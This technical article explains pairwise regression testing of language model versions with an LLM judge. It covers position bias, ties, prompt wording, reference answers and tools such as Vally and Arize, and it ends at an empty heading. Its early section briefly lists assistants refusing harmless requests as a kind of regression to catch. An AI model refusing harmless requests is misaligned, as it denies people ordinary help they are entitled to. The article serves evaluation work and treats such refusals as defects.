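# Pairwise judging of new model versions against a known-good baseline: how it catches regressions and where it fails

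## What it means to judge a new model version against an old one

Pairwise regression judging is a way to test a new version of a language model before it replaces the version in use. The developer runs the same prompts through the new version (the candidate) and an earlier version whose behaviour is known to be acceptable (the baseline). Another language model, the judge, reads each pair of responses and picks the better one. If the candidate loses too often, the developer holds back the release and looks for the cause.

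Judging a new model version against an old one is meant to catch behavioural regressions, which are things the baseline did acceptably and the candidate does worse. Software engineers have long used "regression" for a change that breaks a part of a program that used to work. With language models, the broken part can be hard to name. An assistant may start to pad its answers, refuse harmless requests, or stop following a formatting instruction halfway through a long conversation, all without crashing or logging an error.

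### What changes between versions, and why ordinary tests miss it

A model version includes the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation) and the serving software, which runs the model on many machines and picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. A change to any of these can change behaviour, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both shipped regressions. Companies that build on someone else's model have even less control. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a provider's new release, an edited prompt template or an updated document collection can change what a product does even when the product's own code stays the same.

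An ordinary regression test runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the output with a stored string. That works for a function that sorts a list. It relies on deterministic behaviour and a test oracle, which is a way of knowing the right output, and Zhou says machine learning systems lack both. A chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, so its wording varies when the same prompt is repeated. A request to explain a lease to a tenant also has thousands of good answers, and a string comparison would reject nearly all of them, including the baseline's.

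Loosening the comparison doesn't help much. Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a response shares with a reference text. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model judges, reports that these measures perform poorly on open-ended tasks. Two responses can share almost every word and still mean opposite things, as do "Your refund will arrive this week" and "Your refund will not arrive this week."

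Random variation also makes a single pass or failure weak evidence. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) with a 75% chance of success per attempt. It passes three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time, so an unchanged agent would fail a test that required three passes more often than not.

### Three ways to score a response

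A programmed check is code that inspects the response or its effects. In Anthropic's example, a support agent handles a frustrated customer's refund. Code can confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through, that it did not exceed $100 and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. Such checks are cheap to run and repeatable, but they can reject a valid response that takes an unexpected form. They also cannot measure whether the agent showed empathy, so Anthropic uses a model with a written rubric for that.

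The other two ways use such a model judge. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades a single response, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it sees the prompt and two responses and picks the candidate, the baseline or a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pairwise judging scales badly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. They add that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two responses and are likely to drift if the judge model changes.

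For a release test, this trade-off favours pairwise judging. With only two models, the scaling problem disappears, and successive versions often differ in subtle ways. A judge might give two answers an 8 when it sees them separately, but notice when it reads them side by side that one has dropped a warning. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* also says that language models are better at discriminating between options, but it recommends scoring against specific criteria as well as pairwise comparison. The pairwise advantage was modest at most in early data. In the first-turn results of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes under both methods when ties were excluded. With ties counted, agreement was 66% for pairwise judging and 60% for separate scoring.

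However good the judge, a pairwise verdict shows only how two versions compare, not whether either is acceptable. If both give dangerous advice, one still wins or they tie. The baseline therefore has to be acceptable to begin with, and developers keep programmed checks for anything that must meet a fixed minimum standard.

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, because neither rule-based programs nor text-similarity measures could grade open answers. They had 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers from six models. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. Later benchmarks compared every model with the same baseline. AlpacaEval does this on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues,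 2024) defines its win rate as the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. For Arena-Hard-Auto, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 user queries and used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the baseline. Their judge compares each pair twice, with the positions swapped, because judges tend to favour a position. This makes 1,000 judgments per model and costs about $20.

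A release test uses the same design, with the developer's previous version as the reference model. This makes judging harder, because two successive versions are usually closely matched. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with humans about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched, and nearly 100% of the time when one model was much stronger.

### How a better average hides losses

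A win rate, like accuracy on an exam, is an average, so gains on some items cancel losses on others. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured how much this hides. They took five updates within four families of open-weight models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and ran the old and new versions on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model gave one answer per item, always choosing the most probable next word, so the results were reproducible. They then counted the items that the old version had answered correctly and the new one got wrong.

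| Benchmark | Qwen2.5→3 | Llama-3→3.1 | Mistral v0.2→v0.3 | Qwen2→2.5 | Gemma 1.1→2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% (+2.1) | 29.1% (−0.6) | 28.3% (+1.8) | 27.4% (+8.2) | 24.7% (+14.2) |
| GPQA | 41.5% (+4.5) | 29.4% (+1.1) | 30.2% (+1.3) | 44.9% (+2.5) | 47.2% (+7.6) |
| GSM8K | 2.6% (+3.1) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) |
| MATH | 5.2% (+7.5) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |
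| HumanEval | 12.0% (+1.2) | 19.8% (+6.1) | 23.3% (+13.0) | 10.4% (+6.1) | 25.4% (+18.3) |
| MBPP | 13.5% (+2.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) | 14.0% (+9.4) | 11.7% (+8.5) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

*Share of previously correct items that each update broke, with the change in overall accuracy in percentage points in brackets, from Sheng and Lu.*

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 cells, but on every benchmark, every update also missed some questions that the older model had answered correctly. In the first cell, Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong. Overall accuracy still rose by 2.1 points, or about 63 questions, so Qwen3 must have correctly answered roughly 428 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would see a small improvement but not the 365 regressions.

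Individual losses can be clear-cut. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old Qwen model chose the blue whale and the new one chose the howler monkey. In a word problem about a teacher with five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, the old model correctly answered 7,425. The new model answered 2,925, which is the result you get if you count the weekday classes once instead of five times.

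Some of these percentages overstate the damage. Accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a new version that guesses among four options would miss three quarters of the questions the old version guessed correctly. The 55.2% for Mistral on MATH comes from a weak model that had only 449 correct answers. The study also collected only one answer per question, which isn't enough to distinguish a lasting loss from inconsistent answers by either version. The low figures are harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5 was already strong on GSM8K, yet after the update it missed 31 of the 1,196 questions it had previously answered correctly. That 2.6% is a real loss by Anthropic's standard that a system should pass nearly 100% of its regression suite, the set of tasks it already handles.

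The effect extends beyond small open models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that grade whether a document answers a search query, and counts a regression when the old model matched the human label exactly and its successor did not. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini produced a regression rate of 28.0% under one grading prompt and 11.5% under another. For nearly all the other model families, the second prompt produced the higher rate. A regression rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a developer cannot carry it over from someone else's set-up. Staying with the old version can also mean losing correct grades. Under the first prompt, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7%, while moving back produced one of 21.8%.

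A developer could inspect only the broken items if some easily computed signal identified them. Sheng and Lu tested several signals. Some come from one model, chiefly its confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by how much more probability the new model assigns to its own answer than the old model does. They started with a predictor based on the new model's confidence, then added the other signals one at a time and checked whether the ranking of items by risk improved. They scored each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen broken item ranks above a randomly chosen intact one, where 0.5 is no better than random ranking.

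No signal was best in every case. Confidence alone reached 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.42 for the Gemma update on HumanEval, which is worse than chance. Signals that compare the two versions helped most often on programming and MATH, though the gains on MATH appeared in only three of the five updates. Combining signals rarely beat the best single one. Low confidence from the old model was a fairly good predictor of which items would break on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84) but a poor one on HumanEval (0.44 to 0.64), so difficulty for the old model doesn't fully explain the breakages. In a sixth update, a boundary case in the study because Llama 3 was so much stronger than Llama 2, the relationship reversed on MMLU-Pro (0.30), and the items that broke tended to be those the old model had answered with more confidence.

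Those scores also depend on knowing which items the old version got right. Without that knowledge, confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model in three chosen cases, and only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Reverting fixes some answers that the new version broke, but it also loses some that the new version had improved.

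For now, a developer has to run both versions and compare them item by item. On benchmarks with an answer key, the developer can check each version's answers against the key. Free text has no key, so a judge compares the two responses to each prompt instead. A win rate computed from the judge's verdicts can hide losses on individual prompts, just as an accuracy score can, so the individual verdicts are worth keeping.

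### The procedure in six steps

1. **Choose the prompts.** They should cover the work that the baseline does acceptably today, because a regression on a task that no prompt touches will stay invisible. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a good start while changes still have large effects. Smaller effects need more.

2. **Obtain both responses.** Send each prompt to the candidate with the system prompt and settings that users will get. Do the same with the baseline, or reuse its stored responses.

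3. **Show them to the judge in both orders.** The judge sees the candidate's response first in one call and second in the other, without the models' names. The two calls together make a swap pair.

4. **Record the verdicts.** If the same model wins in both orders, the swap pair is decisive. If the judge picks the same position both times, so that its preferred model changes with the order, the result is an order flip and counts for neither side. The same goes for ties.

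5. **Aggregate.** The win share is the candidate's wins divided by all decisive pairs, and 50% means parity. Suppose that 500 prompts give 130 wins for the candidate, 170 for the baseline and 200 undecided pairs. The win share is 130/300, or about 43%. The 170 losses also deserve a reading, since they may have a common cause.

6. **Decide.** A release gate, a rule that the developer writes down before seeing the results, turns them into a decision to ship, hold or investigate. It needs a statistical test behind it, because a win share of 43% may reflect a worse model or an unlucky sample of prompts.

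## How a single comparison is made

The wording of the question and the facts supplied with it can change the judge's verdict even when the responses stay the same.

In an invented example, a shop refunds orders within 30 days of purchase, and a customer asks its support assistant to refund a kettle bought 45 days ago. The baseline answers, "We only refund orders within 30 days of purchase, so this one isn't eligible." The candidate answers, "I'm so sorry the kettle didn't work out! You have 60 days to return it, so you're still in time." The candidate's answer is friendlier, but it promises a refund that the shop doesn't give, and the comparison should catch this regression.

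### What the judge receives and returns

A simple judge prompt might read:

> Here are a customer's request and two responses from a support assistant. Which response is better? Explain your reasoning briefly, then answer "1", "2" or "tie". Ignore the order and the length of the responses.

The request and the two responses appear below this, with the responses labelled only "1" and "2". The software hides the model names so that the judge can't favour the newer version for being newer. It records which response is which, then converts the judge's choice of "1" or "2" into a win for the candidate or the baseline.

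The developer can add criteria, such as "accuracy matters more than tone", and a reference answer, which is a response the developer knows to be correct. A source document, here the refund policy, can take the place of the reference answer.

Besides the verdict, the judge can return a probability or a strength of preference, such as "slightly better" or "much better", which helps a developer decide which losses to read first. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that asking the judge for a probability worked better than deriving one from the probabilities the model assigns to its output words. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.12 when the judge gave its own estimate and 0.27 with the derived figure.

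### How the question changes the verdict

| Question to the judge | Without the refund policy | With the refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better? | Probably the candidate's, which is warmer and grants the request | Probably the baseline's, though tone still helps the candidate |
| Which response is more accurate? | A guess or a tie | The baseline's |
| Is the candidate's response worse in any respect? | Probably yes, but perhaps only because it is gushing | Yes, because it promises a refund that the policy rules out |

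*Likely verdicts in the invented refund example.*

With the broad question, the judge can let warmth make up for a false promise. The accuracy question removes that trade-off, but the judge needs the policy to tell which limit is right. Asking whether the candidate is worse in any respect can catch a loss that an overall preference would hide, but it will also raise many false alarms because almost every response is worse than another in some respect. That question also has to name the candidate's label, which changes when the software swaps the order of the responses.

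A stricter prompt doesn't necessarily make a better judge. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) has 403 scenarios in which an assistant should use, or ignore, something the user said earlier. Each scenario has an appropriate response and one with a planted error. When judges were told to identify the relevant evidence before giving a verdict on a single response, they caught more errors but also rejected more good responses. When they were told to fill in a table first, they generally caught fewer errors and rejected fewer good responses.

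Leading questions are a bigger danger. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that inspect the record of an agent's work and found that prompts asserting a fault shifted the verdict far more than prompts that only asked the judge to check for one. On four of five datasets, asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than asserting success did. In the refund example, "Check whether each response states the refund limit correctly" is safer than "The new version has been getting the refund limit wrong".

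Even neutral rewording of the judge prompt can change the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions with two small OpenAI judges, and the majority winner changed in 25% of cases. The response pairs were deliberately close in quality, which makes reversals more likely. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a much larger judge classified the stance a model took in 300 conversations, and 92% of its verdicts stayed the same when it was given a different output format and told to reason first. A developer should still keep the judge prompt fixed between releases, because otherwise a change in the results may come from the prompt.

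### Giving the judge the facts

The refund policy makes so much difference because the judge cannot detect the error without it. Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect on 50 of their scenarios. When they deleted the parts of the conversation that the judge needed, the rate at which it wrongly rejected good responses rose by 55.2 percentage points. Deleting the same number of unrelated turns added only 2.0 points, so the increase came from the missing facts rather than the shorter text.

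A reference answer is shorter than a policy and often helps, but it can mislead. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compares judges that see only reference answers with judges that also see retrieved facts. Among 624 answers, a judge making yes-or-no decisions from the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. If the reference in the kettle case said only "30 days", a judge without the full policy might penalise a response that correctly mentioned a longer limit for faulty goods.

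The judge may also disregard the reference answer it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference anyway. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The problem nearly disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed, so the cause was a conflict with the model's own knowledge. A judge is unlikely to have firm beliefs about one shop's refund limit, but it may well have them about a drug dose or a tax rule that has recently changed.

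### Ties and separate criteria

A developer can force the judge to choose a winner or allow a tie. A forced choice gets a preference from every pair, which is useful when real differences are small. But if two responses are equally good, the judge has to pick based on style, position or chance. Allowing ties lets the judge avoid this, but fewer pairs produce a winner.

Judges seldom declare a tie, even when they can. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open-weight judges pairs of responses that followed every formatting instruction equally well and differed only in style. The judges were asked only about the formatting and could declare a tie, but did so in just 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. When the same judges scored each response alone, they gave both responses the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of pairs. A tie option alone therefore does little to stop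 judges from picking a winner between equally compliant responses, which is one reason to judge each pair in both orders.

If the developer asks the judge one overall question, the judge weighs tone against accuracy in a way the developer can't control. With a separate question for each criterion, the candidate would win on tone and the baseline would win on accuracy. The developer then has to combine the answers, and simply counting wins would produce a tie even though the candidate falsely promised a refund. The developer could avoid this by letting any loss on accuracy decide the comparison.

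*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between asking the judge about each criterion in its own call and asking about all of them at once. With five criteria and both response orders, asking separately takes ten calls per prompt instead of two.

Criteria can make verdicts more consistent even when the judge writes them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. Asking the judge to write its own criteria first reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1%. It also reduced contradictions in the overall ranking, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by 11.0%. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, and its criteria for the kettle request may leave out the refund limit.

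### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge can answer at once or reason through the responses first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models have a "thinking" mode that writes out intermediate reasoning, which the researchers turned on and off while keeping the prompt the same. The test pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark with a known better response in each pair, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers also tried to help the judge without thinking mode by giving it a rubric (a list of written criteria), a reference answer from a stronger model, or worked examples, and by combining several judgments.

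| Set-up (4-billion-parameter judge) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1× |
| Several judgments combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3× |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 7.2–9.0× |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.2–1.6× |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.2–1.3× |
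| Thinking mode | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.5–2.5× |

*Accuracy and relative computation, from Jayarao and colleagues.*

Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points for less than twice the computation. The gains were largest on Reasoning and on Chat Hard, which contains subtle comparisons. On Safety, a rubric did better than thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that judging safety means applying a policy, and their rubric spelled out what a proper refusal looks like. The refund case also depends on policy, and a judge can't work out the limit by reasoning if it isn't in the prompt.

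Thinking also raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 19 points on both Chat and Reasoning. It made little difference on Safety or on Chat Hard, where that model scored only 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The study doesn't show how much large judges gain from thinking. Feng and colleagues, whose tests included stronger models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that deeper reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent.

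A judge's accuracy can depend on whether it writes a short critique, which is different from using a thinking mode, before or after its verdict. Zhang and colleagues had two judges decide whether single responses met given criteria, and took the majority view of three stronger models as the right answer. In five of eight settings, accuracy was highest when the critique came after the verdict. One explanation they suggest is that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. But judges were also more lenient when they wrote the critique after the verdict than when they wrote it first. They recognised more of the criteria that a response met and fewer of those it failed, which is a disadvantage when the aim is to catch regressions. A critique written after the verdict also can't have influenced it, so a developer who reads it to find out why a version lost may be reading a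 rationalisation.

### What current tools do

Microsoft's *Grader* describes the pairwise judge in Vally, a command-line tool for testing agents. The developer runs the baseline and then the candidate on the same tasks and loads the two runs as A and B. The judge must submit a structured form with a winner for each criterion, the size of the difference and its reasoning, and gets up to two reminders if it doesn't. Vally repeats the comparison with the order swapped and merges the results into a score. A score of 1.0 means A is much better, 0.75 means A is slightly better, and 0.5 means a tie. The default pass threshold is 0.5, so a tie passes.

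The direction of the score is easy to misread. Scores above 0.5 favour run A, which is normally the baseline. Microsoft's sample output marks a slight win for A with a tick and a clear win for B with a cross, so when the baseline is run A, a tick can mean that the candidate lost. Automated release systems often use a command's exit code to decide whether to continue, but according to Microsoft's *CLI*, an exit code of 0 from this command means only that the comparison finished.

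Arize, which makes software for evaluating AI applications, publishes a pairwise evaluator that compares a new output with a known-good baseline stored in the dataset. The judge sees the outputs labeled only as "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2" and may declare a tie. By default, the evaluator calls the judge once per pair, with the outputs in random order. Another version calls the judge twice, once in each order, and names a winner only if the two verdicts agree.

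The open-source library LOTUS has a simpler design. In its *Pairwise judge*, the developer writes the question in plain language and the judge returns A or B, with an explanation only on request. If the software can't clearly read the judge's answer, it defaults to A. If the baseline is in the first column (A), every unreadable answer would count as a loss for the candidate.

### Pairwise judging against separate scores

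The main argument for pairwise judging is that separate scores often don't distinguish between two good responses. In Yagubyan's tests, the average scores for the two sets of responses were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Landesberg ran both methods on the same 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

| Method | Ties | Agreement when not tied | Agreement with ties counted as half |
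|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Pairwise verdicts | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

*Agreement with the dataset's reference labels on 7,000 pairs, from Landesberg.*

Most of the gain came from pairs on which the separate scores tied. In 3,662 of these, one response was better according to the reference labels, and the pairwise judge picked it 78.5% of the time. The judge was right 66.3% of the time when the difference in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large. The sample included 500 easy pairs with one deliberately unhelpful response, which raised the overall figures. Landesberg also found that pairwise judging lost its advantage when the task was to choose the best of four responses on a fixed budget, but a release test compares only two.

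Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern. Separate scores put the appropriate response ahead in 63.0% of their pairs and tied in 35.9%, while pairwise verdicts were right in 89.0%. The scores favoured the flawed response in only about 1% of pairs, so nearly all their failures were missed differences.

Separate scores also depend more on who is judging. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated how reliable a ranking of models could become if one judge had unlimited prompts:

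reliability ceiling = M / (M + D)

M is the variation in results that comes from real differences between the models. D is the variation that comes from judges disagreeing about which models are better, and more prompts can't reduce it. When four judges compared models with a fixed baseline in both orders, M was 0.0801 and D was 0.0011, giving a ceiling of 0.986. When a panel of nine judges gave separate scores instead, the ceiling was between 0.600 and 0.792 on four sets of questions.

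That gap overstates the advantage of pairwise judging in a release test. The panel of nine included an old judge and a deliberately weak one. With six current judges, the ceilings for separate scores rose to between 0.798 and 0.929. The pairwise experiment also covered models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini. Two successive versions differ less than those models do, which makes M smaller.

Pairwise judging can magnify differences that don't matter. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Comparative Trap* that judges' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone was stronger in pairwise comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues then tested this on MT-Bench answers. They rewrote the response that a judge had rejected so that it sounded more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing the facts. The judge switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of pairwise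 comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the responses separately.

Some of those switches may be reasonable, because a clear, confident answer can be better for the user. The judges' errors in another of the researchers' experiments are harder to excuse. There, the judges compared a response that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke at least one of them. When the researchers made the faulty response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. Accuracy barely changed when the judges scored each response separately. The refund example is similar, because the more appealing response contains one factual error.

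These results are compatible. Liu and colleagues kept style similar within each pair, so the planted error was the main difference left to notice. Tripathi and colleagues changed the style, and the judges noticed that instead. Seeing two responses side by side makes any difference between them easier to notice, whether or not it matters, and successive model versions often differ in both style and substance.

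A pairwise win also doesn't show that the judge understands the fault. In the study by Liu and colleagues, judges that assessed responses one at a time often misdiagnosed the errors. In 26.6% of cases where a response neglected relevant information, they said that it had used information it should have ignored. A verdict is also only relative, so the comparison would not have revealed the false promise if the baseline had made it too.

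Jeong and colleagues combine the two methods in a procedure called PRePair, in which the judge analyses each response alone before comparing them. PRePair improved results on LLMBar, a benchmark with superficially attractive wrong answers, and beat separate scoring on MT-Bench. In the refund example, the judge would note that one response gives 30 days and the other 60, check each against the policy, and then choose between them.

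## The order in which the two responses are shown

The order of the two responses alone can change a judge's verdict. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. In the refund example, a judge with a strong enough preference for the first position would pick whichever response came first, whether it was the candidate's false promise or the baseline's correct refusal.

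### A simple model of position bias

Let d be the candidate's true margin on a prompt, which is positive if its response is better and negative if it is worse. Let g be the bonus that the judge gives to whatever comes first (a judge that favours the second position has a negative g). Let e be random noise, which differs from one call to the next. Then:

- with the candidate first, the candidate wins if d + g + e > 0
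- with the candidate second, the candidate wins if d − g + e > 0

The two calls of a swap pair can turn out in six ways.

| Candidate first | Candidate second | Result | Condition without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins | Candidate wins | Decisive pair, a win | Better by more than the size of g |
| Baseline wins | Baseline wins | Decisive pair, a loss | Worse by more than the size of g |
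| Candidate wins | Baseline wins | Order flip towards the first position | Margin smaller than g, and g positive |
| Baseline wins | Candidate wins | Order flip towards the second position | Margin smaller than g, and g negative |
| Tie | Tie | Stable tie | – |
| Tie in one order only | Winner in the other | Undecided | – |

*Outcomes of a swap pair. The last column assumes that the judge has to choose a winner.*

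The last column shows that order flips occur on the pairs where d is small, so a developer who discards those pairs also discards the subtle regressions.

In an invented example, a judge without noise compares a candidate with the baseline on 500 prompts. The candidate is much better on 60, much worse on 40, slightly worse on 200 and equal on the other 200. If the position bonus exceeds the slight losses, the verdicts on all 400 closer pairs flip when the order is swapped. The remaining pairs give the candidate 60 wins and 40 losses, a win share of 60%, although it is worse on 240 prompts and better on only 60. Counting each flip as half a win lowers its share to 52%, which still puts it ahead of the baseline.

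Noise makes this effect less sharp. Suppose that a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, with independent noise that follows the usual logistic curve. Swapping the order will change its verdict on 52% of equal pairs, 50% of pairs where an unbiased judge would favour the baseline 60% of the time, and only 10% of pairs where an unbiased judge would favour the baseline 95% of the time. The pairs where the verdict stays the same still provide some evidence of small regressions. When an unbiased judge would favour the baseline 60% of the time, the baseline wins in both orders 2.25 times as often as the candidate does, whatever the size of the bonus, though a larger bonus makes both outcomes rarer.

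A judge can give the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt and still change that verdict when the two responses are swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open-weight judges with the randomness switched off. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47 of them.

### A false regression between identical models

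Position bias distorts the results most when each model always takes the same position. Suppose a developer compares a baseline model with a candidate that is an exact copy of it on 500 prompts, and always shows the baseline's response first. If the judge picks the first response 60% of the time, the candidate wins about 200 comparisons, or 40%.

With no real difference between the models, the standard error of the win rate (the typical size of its random error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The result is 10 points below parity, or about 4.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tests, so the developer would confidently report a regression that doesn't exist. Adding prompts makes this worse because it shrinks the random error but not the bias. With 2,000 prompts, the same 10-point gap would be nearly nine standard errors.

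Putting the candidate first creates the opposite problem, because it can hide a regression. If an unbiased judge would give the candidate 40% of the wins, the same position bonus raises its share to 50%, which makes it look as good as the baseline.

### How often the order changes the verdict

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured order flips on summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four open-weight models wrote the summaries and had to revise them until nearly all the summaries were within 10% of the same target length. Each of four judges compared every pair of models on every article in both orders, which gave 1,200 swap pairs per judge. The judges saw the article either before or after the two summaries and had to pick a winner. In a second run, they could also answer "Equal".

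| Judge | Layout | Picked first twice | Picked second twice | All order flips | Any disagreement between orders with "Equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 11% | 17% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summaries first | 10% | 36% | 46% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 15% | 12% | 27% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | Summaries first | 8% | 40% | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 19% | 6% | 25% | 39% |
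| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries first | 11% | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52% | 1% | 53% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 7% | 26% | 33% | 31% |

*Share of 1,200 swap pairs, rounded, from Zarei and colleagues. The last column counts order flips and ties declared in only one order.*

The flip rate ranged from 24% to 53% under forced choice. Which position the judges favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 overwhelmingly favoured the first summary when the article came first, and mostly favoured the second when the article came last. In seven of the eight settings, judges favoured the summary next to the article. The value of g therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt, and moving the source document within the prompt may reverse it.

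Allowing "Equal" reduced outright order flips in seven of the eight settings. But judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose in six. With the article first, the option raised DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate from 53% to 70%, even though the judge answered "Equal" in only one of its 1,200 swap pairs.

Some judges favour the second position much more strongly than that. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the order effects of three judges on pairs of summaries from the SummEval dataset. The model gives each pair an underlying preference and each judge an order effect, which is added when a response comes first and subtracted when it comes second.

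| Judge | Estimated order effect | Implied chance of picking the second of two equal responses | Picked first twice | Picked second twice | Other inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 1 | 794 | 113 |

*Estimates and counts from Zhang, Meng and colleagues. The implied chance follows from their formula and leaves out ties.*

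The range for DeepSeek-V4-Flash includes zero, so the model may have no consistent preference for either position. It still produced 106 order flips, split between the two directions. A judge can therefore have little average bias and still give many verdicts that depend on the order.

Larger and newer judges also sometimes change their verdicts when the order is swapped. In *mimeo* (2026), a study of agents with skills compiled from experts' public writing, the two verdicts in a swap pair agreed 54% to 88% of the time for Claude Opus 5, 54% to 79% for GPT-5.6 Terra Pro and 32% to 71% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, across four sets of comparisons. The judges could declare ties, so some of the disagreements were between a tie and a winner rather than between opposite winners. The figures also come from one unusual task, and they can't show whether judges in general have improved.

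Swapping the order of the two responses often leaves the overall winner unchanged, even when it changes individual verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the same model won all ten repeat runs in either order, with both judges. But that model was clearly stronger, and the paper notes that a consistent preference for it could mask position bias on near-ties. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents, is more reassuring for release tests. All five of its summary measures kept their direction after a swap, both for a clearly unequal pair and for a close pair built on the same model. Two checks of this kind don't rule out a problem with another judge or prompt.

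### Which pairs flip

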